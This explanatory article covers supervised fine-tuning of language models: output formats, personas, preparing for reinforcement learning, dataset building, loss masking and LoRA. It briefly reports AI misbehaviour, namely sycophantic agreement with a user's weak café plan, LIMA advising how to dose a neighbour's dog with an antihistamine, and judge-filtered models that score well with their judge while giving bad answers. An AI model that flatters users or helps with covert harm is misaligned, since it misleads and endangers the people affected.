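# Supervised fine-tuning for behavioural control: output formats, stable personas and starting points for reinforcement learning

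## What supervised fine-tuning does and where it sits in training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes how a language model behaves after its main training. Developers write or generate example responses to a set of prompts, then train the model to make those responses more likely. They use SFT to make a model keep to an output format, to give it a steady character, and to prepare it for reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces its own responses, each response is scored, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

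### From next tokens to an assistant

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, the smallest model has a vocabulary of 64,256 tokens and the others have 250,624. Given some text, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate a response, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore give different responses.

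The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. Pretraining is the first stage and takes most of the computing. The weights start at arbitrary values, and each update raises the probability of the token that actually came next in a huge body of web pages, code and scientific writing. The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. The model that pretraining produces is called a base model.

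A base model continues the text it is given, which limits its usefulness. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) prompts Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built from Llama 3.1, names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms and stops. Both models give the correct name, but they differ in the kind of text each makes likely after a question.

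SFT starts that change with the same next-token training as before, on different text. Each training example, or demonstration, pairs a prompt (sometimes with earlier turns of a conversation) with a response for the model to imitate. A chat template wraps every message in special tokens that mark who is speaking, and ends the input with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. After enough demonstrations, that marker alone makes an answer the likely continuation. Developers usually compute the training loss only on the response tokens, so the model learns to write answers and not users' questions. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists what SFT had to add to a base model already fluent in its target languages: following a request, producing a final answer, calling tools, holding a conversation, and using the language and script the user asked for.

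Researchers disagree about how much more than this SFT can teach. The LIMA paper of 2023 trained a model on 1,000 examples and argued that knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining, so that later training mostly selects a format for talking to users. Lambert agrees that a few thousand examples can change a model's manner a great deal, but he objects that gains on chat evaluations do not always carry over to harder skills, and that post-training (everything after pretraining) has since changed much more than models' style. The two positions are similar on formats and manners of speaking.

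### Imitation and reward

An SFT update raises the probability of each token in a given demonstration. In RL, the model samples several responses to a prompt, the responses are scored, and the update makes high-scoring ones more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The scores may come from a program that checks a sum, a reward model (a model trained on people's choices between responses), or an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's responses). Lambert describes SFT as tuning each token and RL as tuning the whole response. He also points out that RL shows a model which responses to avoid, which a set of good examples can't do directly.

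In RL, the policy is the model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. On-policy data are responses sampled from the model under training, and off-policy data are responses that people or other models wrote. Most demonstrations are off-policy, which leads to SFT's best-known weakness, distribution shift. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares SFT to behaviour cloning, an older method of learning from an expert's actions without a reward signal, and notes that both have this weakness. The model is trained to predict each token from the expert's preceding text, but in use it predicts from its own. One odd token can create a context that no demonstration covered, where the next token is more likely to be odd too, and the errors compound. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and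 colleagues, 2026) adds that off-policy expert responses can damage abilities the model already had. Some of the methods it surveys therefore have the model rewrite the expert's answers in its own words first.

Two quantities describe how training changes a policy. In a simplified example, the first token of a reply to a request for structured data can only be an opening brace or the word "Sure". Before fine-tuning, the model gives each a probability of 0.5. Afterwards, it gives the brace 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1.

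Entropy, the sum of $-p\log_2 p$ over the possible tokens, measures how widely the model spreads its probability. Here it falls from 1 bit before fine-tuning to about 0.47 bits after. If the brace had all the probability, the entropy would be zero and every sample would begin with a brace.

KL divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another. Here it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{after}\,\|\,\text{before}) = 0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}.$$

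The KL divergence would be zero if nothing had changed. The order matters, and exchanging "before" and "after" gives about 0.74 bits. If a model's probabilities went from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9, its entropy would stay the same, but the KL divergence would be about 2.5 bits. In RL, developers commonly subtract from the reward a multiple of the KL divergence between the current policy and the one that RL started from. This keeps the model from moving too far from what it could already do as it is trained for higher reward. Where SFT came first, the starting policy is the fine-tuned checkpoint.

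### The order of the stages

The arrangement of SFT first and RL afterwards owes its standing to InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its base model GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

1. The contractors wrote demonstrations, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts.
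2. The contractors ranked alternative responses to about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model to predict the rankings.
3. The team trained the fine-tuned model with RL against that reward model, on 31,000 prompts.

Labellers preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% of the time if GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. These results reflect the combined effect of all three training steps, so they don't show how much SFT contributes alone.

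*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is the best place to see current practice because it released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints for its models, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters. Pretraining ran for up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens followed, with more mathematics, code and question answering, and then a stage that taught the model to handle long inputs. Post-training of the reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, began with SFT on examples with long written-out reasoning, followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO) and then RL with verifiable rewards. DPO trains on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. Verifiable rewards are scores that a program can compute, such as whether code passes its tests. The Instruct model, which answers without the written reasoning, went through its own SFT, DPO and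 RL. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), it started from the reasoning model's SFT checkpoint because that improved its mathematics and code without making its answers longer.

The 32-billion-parameter Think model took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 processors. The stages up to the base model took roughly 47 days and post-training took 9, including repeated runs of each post-training stage with different settings.

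The boundary between base model and assistant is less clear than it was in 2022. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and reasoning traces into midtraining, and the K2-Horizon team similarly added records of agents at work, already formatted with the chat template. Such a "base model" has already been trained on much assistant-like text before SFT begins.

Developers commonly run SFT before RL, and there are reasons to do so, but they don't all order the stages of post-training the same way. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that the Swiss Apertus project runs SFT, then RL, then DPO. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) begins post-training with general SFT and later trains the model on its own responses, guided by several specialist teacher models. For the largest K2-Horizon model, the developers trained five specialists by RL straight from the midtraining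 checkpoint, merged their weights, and then used SFT to repair the remaining gaps, including unfamiliar formats for agent software. Ettinger and colleagues also released Olmo 3 RL-Zero, which goes from base model to RL with no SFT.

### Three uses

Suppose a company wants software to read its invoices. The prompt holds the text of a bill: number 4471, Harlow Plumbing, 3 March 2026, £412.50. The wanted response is a record in JSON, a plain-text notation for labelled data that other programs can read:

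```
{"invoice_number": "4471", "supplier": "Harlow Plumbing",
 "date": "2026-03-03", "total": 412.50}
```

A general assistant extracting data from invoices may get every figure right and still break the program that reads its output, because it opens with a friendly sentence or labels the sum "total" on one invoice and "amount" on the next. Training on demonstrations that always use the same labels, with nothing before or after the record, makes these errors rarer. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) lists response formatting, instruction following and use of the chat template among the things SFT teaches.

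The target can also be a persona, meaning the character a model presents through its manner, expressed values and typical reactions. For example, a user shows an assistant a plan for a café, and the assistant points out that the rent exceeds the forecast takings. The user replies that the lease is already signed and friends love the idea, and asks the assistant to be more positive. Many models would then find merits in the plan. The demonstration response for this turn acknowledges the lease, stands by the objection about the rent and offers to go through the figures. Such a response can be worded in many ways, so a parser cannot check it and developers use human readers or an LLM judge. This kind of pressure also builds over several turns, and training sets can lack long conversations. Xu and colleagues say their own mixture has few of them, with roughly 30,000 of its 3.7 million text examples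 running to three or more turns.

The remaining use of SFT is to prepare a model for RL. A tool call is structured output that another program executes, for instance a flight search with an origin, a destination and a date. Suppose developers use RL to teach a model to book trips, rewarding each correct booking. If the model gets the name of an argument wrong, the search never runs and the reward is zero, even if the plan was sensible. If the model writes a valid call once in 1,000 attempts and RL samples eight attempts per task, the chance that at least one of the eight contains a valid call is 0.8%. When all eight rewards are zero, the update has no signal to learn from. If a round of SFT raises the rate of valid calls to one in two, the chance becomes 99.6%. Papers often call this round the "cold start", although it gives RL a warm start. Its examples need to work in practice, so Xu and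 colleagues chose tool-use data whose recorded calls had been checked by running them, rather than by an LLM judge alone.

### What "predictable behaviour" means

In all three cases the developer wants predictable behaviour, which here means that the model gives the wanted behaviour a high probability, even on prompts unlike those in the training data.

SFT makes unwanted tokens less likely, but each still has some chance of appearing. Those small chances add up over a response, because the probability of the whole is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each of 200 tokens has a 99.9% chance of being acceptable given the ones before it, the whole response is acceptable only about 82% of the time. Lambert writes that modern models follow their chat templates "with perfect consistency", and for a pattern present in every training example that may be a fair description of what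 people observe. But even a very high success rate allows failures, and a company that processes a million invoices at 99.5% would have 5,000 of them. A developer who needs guaranteed valid syntax has to add something outside the weights, such as constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the format.

The harder half of the definition concerns unfamiliar prompts. InstructGPT provides some encouraging evidence. Ouyang and colleagues found that it could follow instructions about computer code, and sometimes instructions in other languages, although both were very rare in its fine-tuning data. But it still made up facts and accepted questions with false premises. It had also been trained with RL, so its success on unfamiliar prompts can't be credited to SFT alone.

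SFT can teach a model to overuse a behaviour. Xu and colleagues reasoned that a model which sees tools only in examples that call them never learns when not to call them, so they added tool descriptions to 131,557 conversations in which the right response uses no tools. They had a different problem with prompt length. After SFT on sequences of up to 16,384 tokens, the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model kept its scores on short inputs, but its score on a test of retrieval from inputs of 262,144 tokens fell from 54.8 to 8.3. An evaluation on prompts of the usual length would not have shown this drop. The team added another round of SFT at the full length before starting RL.

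## Building the set of example responses

SFT also teaches any unintended habits that the demonstrations contain, so most of a developer's control over the result lies in the data. The work usually runs in this order:

1. Write down the behaviour and its exceptions.
2. Collect prompts that cover real use.
3. Produce one or more candidate responses to each prompt.
4. Filter out the responses that fail.
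5. Rewrite the ones that are nearly right.
6. Remove duplicates and anything that overlaps with the tests.
7. Mix the result with general data.

Developers vary the order in which they select and check examples. *InfiAlign* (2025) describes a pipeline for reasoning data that first picks examples within topic clusters, favouring longer responses. It then checks their format, has a language model regenerate answers that fail verification, and discards those that fail every attempt.

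### The rule and the prompts

The written rule matters most where the behaviour has exceptions. For an invoice extractor, it has to specify what the record looks like when a bill has no invoice number, when the document is a credit note with a negative total, and when the page isn't an invoice. For the café assistant, the rule is to keep the objection about the rent when the owner only asks for a more positive answer, and to drop it when the owner shows that the rent figure was wrong. If the examples cover only the first situation, the model could learn to keep its objections whatever the user says.

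Each exception then needs prompts, and so does ordinary use. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on data for reasoning models. Each time, they changed one step of the pipeline, built 31,600 examples, fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks in maths, code and science. They tried 27 sources of code questions, 21 of maths and 14 of science. The best code source beat the worst by 17.2 points, and neither human-written nor machine-generated questions were reliably better. Code questions from the two best sources gave an average score of 41.3, compared with 36.4 for questions from sixteen sources.

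An earlier experiment supports variety. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared training on 2,000 answers from Stack Exchange, where the questions are varied, with training on 2,000 articles from wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question. The model trained on Stack Exchange gave better responses, although the team notes that the two sites may differ in other ways. This is compatible with the result from Guha and colleagues, which seems to count against variety, because one good source can contain very varied questions and each source they added ranked below those already in the mix. For a format or a persona, the best guide to choosing examples is what users will actually send, since a maths benchmark can't reveal that the set has no scanned bill with two totals.

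Harder prompts tend to be more useful. Guha and colleagues had a language model rate the difficulty of code questions and kept the hardest. For maths and science, they kept the questions to which a model wrote the longest answers. The best filters raised average scores by about 4% for maths and 6% for code compared with random selection. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) describes a method that scores every problem for difficulty, splits each source into an easy and a hard cluster, and discards the easy one. It then takes $N_s = N\cdot\mathrm{softmax}_s(\bar d_s)$ examples from source $s$, where $N$ is the total wanted and $\bar d_s$ is the average difficulty of the source's remaining problems. If two sources have averages of 1 and 2, the harder one supplies about 73% of the examples.

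### Where the responses come from

Responses can come from people, from a stronger model, or from the model itself working under a temporary instruction.

People can apply judgement that nobody has managed to write down, but their time is expensive and their styles differ. Zhou and colleagues wrote 200 responses themselves in a uniform tone and called the work laborious. They also removed forum answers that were written in the first person or referred to other answers, and changed the usual opening of wikiHow articles from "This article" to "The following answer".

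A stronger model, usually called the teacher, produces responses quickly and in a consistent style. Jiang and colleagues found that application studies between 2023 and 2025 moved from labels bought through commercial interfaces to data generated by open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best model isn't necessarily the best teacher. DeepSeek-R1 beats QwQ-32B by 9 points on one code benchmark and by 23 on a set of engineering entrance questions, yet Guha and colleagues got better students from QwQ-32B. With code questions, QwQ-32B's students averaged 44.2 and DeepSeek-R1's averaged 42.3. With maths questions, the averages were 44.2 and 41.6. Students of a third teacher, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, averaged only about 30. One explanation, which Yu and colleagues take from Li and colleagues (2026), is that students learn more from a teacher whose reasoning converges on an answer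 than from one that explores many branches. A teacher can also pass on traits that no reader would notice in its responses.

The third option starts from the model that is about to be trained. The developer puts an instruction $c$ in front of each prompt $x$, for example "if the user pushes back without new facts, keep your objection and explain it", and samples a response $y$. Before training, the developer deletes the instruction and keeps the pair $(x, y)$. The training loss is then

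$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid c,x)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before training and $\pi_\theta$ is the model under training. The loss is lowest when $\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)=\pi_0(\cdot\mid c,x)$, so the model learns to behave without the instruction as it used to behave with it. Researchers often call this context distillation. It only works for behaviour that the instruction can already bring out, and some responses mention the instruction ("as you asked, I'll stay firm"), so the filter has to catch those.

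| Source | Cost per response | Consistency | Distance from the model's own distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | High | Varies between writers unless someone edits to one style | Usually large |
| Stronger model | Low to moderate | High, for its mistakes and pet phrases too | Depends on the teacher |
| The model with a temporary instruction | Low | High, within the model's ability | Usually small |

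These are general tendencies, and the cost depends on how much checking each response needs. Off-policy responses can damage existing abilities, so it helps to estimate how far a response is from what the model would write itself, for example from the average log-probability that the model assigns to its tokens before fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues describe a method that chooses, from several teacher responses, the one to which the student model assigns the highest probability. For behavioural data, this choice should come after filtering, since the most probable reply to the café owner may well be the flattering one.

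### What filtering removes

The usual filter is rejection sampling, in which a model writes several candidates for each prompt and the developer keeps only those that pass a check. Suppose there are 2,000 prompts with four candidates each, and 70% of the 8,000 candidates pass. If failures are independent and equally likely on every prompt, all four candidates fail with probability $0.3^4 = 0.0081$, so only about 16 of the 2,000 prompts end up with no passing response.

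In practice, some prompts fail more often than others. Suppose that 1,500 of the prompts are easy, with a 90% pass rate, and 500 are hard, with a 10% pass rate. The overall rate is still 70%. An easy prompt almost never fails all four attempts, but a hard one does so with probability $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$, so about 328 hard prompts drop out of the set. Hard prompts made up a quarter of the original set but account for only 200 of the 5,600 passing responses, or 3.6%. Because $(1-p)^4$ is a convex function of the pass rate $p$, any variation in pass rate between prompts raises the expected number of lost prompts above what a uniform rate with the same average would give.

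Rastogi, Dharashivkar and Varma (2025), in *Aryabhata*, sampled four solutions to each of 130,073 questions for an Indian engineering entrance exam. About 64% of the solutions were correct, so if failures were independent, about 2,100 questions would have no correct solution. The actual number was 31,470, nearly a quarter of the set. Another 67,247 questions had four correct solutions, about three times as many as independence predicts. Some of the 31,470 may have a wrong answer key, and these counts can't separate those from questions that were too hard for the model. Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, found a similar split on another maths dataset. Their model almost always solved about 40% of the problems and almost always failed on about 18%.

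The filter drops the prompts on which the model most needs an example, because the model already handles the rest. This can also happen with behavioural data. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), which deals with models that agree too readily with their users, drops a prompt if none of five attempts passes the filter. The paper charts how many prompts each model lost this way, and that count is worth recording for any filtered dataset. For the café assistant, the missing prompts would probably be those where the user pushes hardest.

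The simplest remedy is to try again on the prompts that failed. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives an example schedule of 2 attempts, then 10, then 100, with each round covering only the problems that still have no correct answer. In the example above, 20 more attempts on each of the 328 lost prompts would take 6,560 extra generations and leave about 40 prompts without a response. A stronger model can also do the sampling. In *Magistral* (2025), Mistral AI prepared problems for RL by grading the whole original set again with a better model, since the earlier one would probably have discarded hard problems as unsolvable. Rastogi and colleagues kept their 31,470 unsolved questions for RL, and used only about 10% of the solutions to questions with four correct answers. For a few hundred behavioural prompts, people can write the missing responses.

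Deng and colleagues include failures in their demonstrations, which contain one or more wrong attempts, each followed by a fixed prompt to reflect, and then a correct solution. A problem gets more wrong attempts when the teacher fails on it often and in different ways. Across six maths benchmarks, this raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score from 27.9 to 34.0 with 15,000 training problems, and by about 3 points with 100,000. The method excludes problems with no correct solution, so it doesn't help with the hardest ones. It also wouldn't suit the invoice extractor, since a response that starts with a broken record would crash the program even if it then corrected the record.

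Filtering the answers in reasoning data may not be worth the effort. Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 answers to maths questions, applied various filters and trained on 31,600 of the answers that passed. A random selection gave an average of 41.6, while answers verified by a GPT model gave 40.0. Keeping all 63,200 gave 41.9. Verification may have lowered the average by removing hard questions, but the experiment didn't test this. Yu and colleagues also cite Chandra and colleagues (2025), who found that reasoning paraphrased by a language model could beat human-written solutions even when it contained errors. I would not extend this to formats or personas, where the error is part of what the model learns. If 5% of the invoice records lack a closing brace, training pushes the model towards leaving it out 5% of the time.

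### Rewriting, duplicates and test overlap

A response that fails on one point is often worth repairing. Yu and colleagues describe a method in which a stronger model makes the smallest edits that correct the faulty steps, which keeps most of the text close to what the student would write. In the café example, an editor might replace only the sentence that gives in about the rent. A rewrite can also add the reasons behind a response, which Anthropic has tested separately. Any revised response should go through the filter again, because the changes can introduce new faults.

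Duplicate questions seem to have little effect on accuracy. Guha and colleagues compared leaving them in, removing exact copies, and removing near copies as well, each with 1, 4 or 16 answers per question. On the science data, all nine combinations averaged between 34.2 and 36.2. The final dataset has 16 answers per question, with exact copies removed for maths and science but not for code. There is a stronger reason to remove near copies from a behavioural set, because they can end up in both the training and test data. If 300 bills from Harlow Plumbing differ only in date and total, a model can pass the test by learning one supplier's layout.

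Decontamination means removing training examples that overlap with the tests. Guha and colleagues discard a training question if it has a character-level similarity of at least 75% to a test question or shares any run of 13 tokens with one. To check this method, they planted 3,092 test questions among 3,000 clean ones, some copied exactly and others altered with synonyms, new formatting or extra surrounding text. It missed 12 of the planted questions and wrongly removed 1.4% of the clean ones. Those thresholds won't suit every dataset. Invoices, for example, share standard lines about payment terms that can easily run to 13 tokens, so the 13-token rule would discard many invoices that have nothing else in common with the test set.

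Training and test prompts can also overlap because of the people who write them. Zhou and colleagues had one group of authors write the training prompts and another write the test prompts, but they admitted that the groups were in contact and came to share some assumptions.

The last step is to mix in general data, such as ordinary questions, code and conversation, so that the training set also includes prompts where the new behaviour doesn't belong. There is little firm guidance on proportions. Guha and colleagues ran many experiments but still took the ratio for their final dataset (850,000 maths, 250,000 code and 100,000 science examples) from their previous one. Jiang and colleagues mention a method that learns the share of each domain by minimising the loss on held-out data, which is reasonable if the held-out data resemble real use.

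### Quantity and quality

LIMA is usually cited for the view that a small, carefully chosen dataset is enough. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 750 examples from community websites, 200 that they wrote themselves and 50 from an existing instruction dataset. Crowd workers rated the model's responses as equal to or better than GPT-4's on 43% of 300 prompts, and equal to or better than those of OpenAI's DaVinci003 on 65%. In tests with a smaller model, removing the quality filters lowered helpfulness by half a point on a six-point scale, while increasing the amount of data up to 16-fold brought no improvement.

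These tests mostly measured whether people and language models liked the answers. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared LIMA's 1,000 examples with 1,000 examples made for a particular task, either school maths or questions that need several steps, and found that the task-specific examples gave much higher accuracy. Yet on the maths problems GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers, even though many were wrong. The LIMA examples had taught the model a style that GPT-4o liked, but not how to solve the problems.

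Later work on reasoning supports part of the LIMA claim. Yu and colleagues report that fewer than 1,000 well-chosen examples are often enough to bring out reasoning in a capable model, and that one group managed it with ten. But accuracy can keep rising with far more data. Guha and colleagues found that scores improved from 316 examples to 31,600, and on most benchmarks they were still improving at around a million. Their final 7-billion-parameter model, trained on 1.2 million examples, scored 53% on the 2025 edition of a US school mathematics competition, against 38% for a DeepSeek model of the same size. Scores on two easier maths tests had nearly levelled off by then, and scores on a set of expert questions barely improved with more data.

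The evidence on response length is less settled. Yu and colleagues cite one study in which length mattered more than problem difficulty, and another in which accuracy rose with length and then fell, with the best length depending on the task and the model. They warn that most such findings are correlations, because longer responses also tend to come from harder problems and different teachers. The OpenThoughts experiments are consistent with that warning, since picking maths questions that draw long answers helped, but picking the shortest answers to the chosen questions made little difference to the average.

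For behaviour, the total number of examples may matter less than the number covering each situation. The original LIMA data had no multi-turn conversations, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in live tests. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 multi-turn dialogues, it failed on 1 of 46, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. This is a large change for 3% more data, though the test covered only ten conversations.

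### Defects and their symptoms

Contradictory examples make a model inconsistent. Suppose that when a bill has no number, 60% of the demonstrations write an empty value and 40% leave the label out. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those frequencies, so training pushes the model towards using each form at about that rate, and it can produce different records from the same bill on different runs. More training won't fix this, so the developer has to choose one form and correct the examples that use the other.

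A repeated opening phrase is easy to miss when reading responses one at a time. Zhou and colleagues deliberately began many of their answers by acknowledging the question, and early experiments suggested that the consistency helped. But when the phrase is an accident of the teacher's style, the trained model may use it where it doesn't fit, such as replying "great question" to someone who has just described a bereavement. Sorting the dataset by the first five words of each response reveals repeated openings in a few minutes.

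If the example set lacks refusals and edge cases, the model confidently answers prompts that it should handle differently. LIMA's training set had 13 examples of full or partial refusal. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It did worst when the intent was implicit. For example, a user annoyed by a neighbour's barking dog asked for something to slip into its food that would "look natural", and the model recommended an antihistamine and explained how to give it.

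Judge errors are harder to notice because the bad responses have already passed the filter. If the judge in the filtering example accepts every good response and 5% of the bad ones, about 0.6% of the responses it accepts on easy prompts are bad. On hard prompts, only 10% of candidates are good and the judge wrongly accepts another 4.5%, so 31% of accepted responses are bad. Sampling more on hard prompts adds responses with the same error rate. The trained model then scores well with the same judge, but people who read its answers to hard prompts find the kinds of bad response the judge accepted. A random sample of accepted responses would be mostly easy cases, so human checks should concentrate on prompts where few candidates passed.

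## Setting up the training run

Once the examples are ready, the developer has to decide how to turn them into tokens, which tokens count towards the loss, and how far each update moves the weights. Mistakes at this stage rarely stop a run or make the loss curve look unusual, but the model behaves wrongly in use.

### The loss and its gradient

For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $T$ tokens, the SFT loss is

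$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the response tokens before position $t$. Suppose a response has four tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, their losses are 0.11, 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30. The total is 3.32 and the mean is 0.83. The last token alone accounts for 69% of the total.

To see how the loss changes the model, start from the raw scores, or logits. The model computes a logit $z_k$ for every token $k$ in the vocabulary and converts the logits to probabilities with $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. If the demonstration's token at this position is $y$, the loss there is

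$$-\log p_y = -z_y + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

Now differentiate with respect to $z_k$. The first term gives $-1$ when $k$ is the demonstration's token and 0 otherwise, and the second gives $p_k$. So

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbf{1}[k=y],$$

which is the predicted probability minus the "one-hot" target (1 for the demonstration's token, 0 for all others). An update goes against the gradient, so it pushes the demonstration's token up in proportion to $1-p_y$ and pushes every other token down in proportion to its probability. In the example, the upward pushes are 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. The least likely token gets nine times the push of the most likely one.

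The source of the responses matters because it affects how much of each update goes towards the new behaviour. When a response is close to the model's own style, most of its tokens are already likely, and the few unlikely ones tend to carry the new behaviour. A response in a foreign style has unlikely tokens throughout, including in its punctuation, stock phrases and paragraph breaks, so a large part of each update trains the model to copy those features. These updates change the same weights that the model uses for everything else.

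Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make the last point precise in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*. They prove that, under some smoothness assumptions, one update can raise the loss on old tasks by at most about $C\eta\sqrt{L}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate (the multiplier that sets the size of an update), $L$ is the loss on the current batch and $C$ is a constant. This is only an upper bound, so a high-loss batch may do no damage. Based on this bound, they designed a schedule that lowers the learning rate when the loss is high. They tested it on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model learning facts about invented authors. Ordinary SFT reached 83.5% on the new facts and lost an average of 9.6 points on four general benchmarks. The adaptive schedule reached 83.3% and lost nothing on average. Methods that gave unlikely tokens less weight in the loss learned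 fewer of the facts.

### From conversations to training tokens

The chat template must be the same in training and in use. Lambert describes the usual three roles: system (for standing instructions), user and assistant. The tokenizer must encode each of the template's markers as a single token. If the training code splits a marker into ordinary characters, or the deployed software uses another model's template, the model receives input in a format it wasn't trained on. Typical symptoms are stray role markers in the output, or a model that does well in the developer's own tests but behaves as if untrained in the product.

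Masking excludes chosen tokens from the loss. Suppose each training example for an invoice extractor contains a 1,500-token invoice and a 40-token record. Without masking, 97% of the tokens in the loss would come from the invoice. The loss would fall as the model got better at writing invoices, but the records would improve little, and the model might follow a record with another invoice. A mask that runs a token or two too far hides the record's opening brace, so the model gets no training on how to begin and still starts some replies with "Sure".

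For conversations with several turns, the developer must also decide which assistant turns to compute the loss on. Lambert describes two common choices, the final turn only or every turn. In the café example, suppose the assistant praises the plan in its first reply and brings up the rent only in its second. With a loss on every turn, the model also learns the praise. With a loss on the final turn only, the model isn't trained on opening replies, so its first answers may keep their old manner while later ones change. A developer can also split a conversation of $N$ turns into $N$ examples, each ending at a different assistant reply, and drop the examples that end in a reply the model shouldn't imitate.

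The end-of-response token must also count towards the loss. Some software pads short examples with the end token and then masks every copy of it, including the one that marks the end of the response. The model then answers correctly but keeps generating until it hits the length limit. This can happen to some extent even with a correct mask, because a response of several thousand tokens has only one ending, so the model gets little practice at producing it. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model on long written-out reasoning. After one pass through the data, the model ended only 24% of its responses within 30,000 tokens. After 32 passes, it ended close to 89%.

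Packing puts several short examples into one training sequence to reduce the computation used on padding. The attention mask should stop each example from attending to the ones before it. If it doesn't, a model trained to turn invoices into records, for example, learns to write each record with unrelated invoices in its context, which it won't have in use. This problem isn't obvious from the training loss, but it can be tested directly by checking that an example has the same loss alone as in a pack.

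Truncation cuts examples that exceed the maximum length. Cutting the end removes the closing brace and the end token, so the trained model's long outputs break off or run on, while its short ones look fine. Cutting the start can remove the part of the bill that contains the invoice number. The response still includes the number, so the model learns to supply values missing from its input and invents them in use. Discarding overlong examples, as Kopiczko and colleagues did above 10,000 tokens, is safer, provided the developer checks which kinds of example are lost.

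### Averaging the loss

A batch is the group of examples behind one update, and there are two ways to average its loss. Suppose one response has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 2 and another has 90 tokens with a mean loss of 0.5. Averaging over all the tokens gives

$$\frac{10\times 2 + 90\times 0.5}{100} = 0.65,$$

whereas averaging the two means gives $(2+0.5)/2 = 1.25$. The per-token average favours long responses, since the 90-token response supplies 90% of the weight. The mean of means gives each response half, so a token in the short response counts nine times as much as a token in the long one. In the general loss that Yu and colleagues set out, where every token can have its own weight, the mean of means amounts to dividing each token's weight by the length of its response.

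The right average depends on the dataset. If a set mixes 40-token invoice records with 400-token café replies, the per-token average gives a café reply ten times the influence of a record. For the same reason, short refusals among long answers may have very little effect on training. The mean of means prevents this, but it also magnifies any oddity in a very short response.

Developers can accidentally average the loss the wrong way. When a batch doesn't fit in memory, the software processes it in pieces and adds up the gradients. If it takes a per-token mean within each piece and then averages the pieces, a token's influence depends on which examples share its piece. The same settings can then produce different models on different hardware. Software bugs have also distorted published comparisons.

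### Full fine-tuning or LoRA

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix $W$, it uses

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, the rank $r$ is small, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 64, $A$ and $B$ together have about 524,000, or 3.1% as many. $B$ starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins.

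According to *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many processors as running the model, while LoRA needs only slightly more than running it. One server can also hold many adapters (the trained $A$ and $B$ matrices) for a single model, so the invoice extractor and the café assistant could share one set of original weights.

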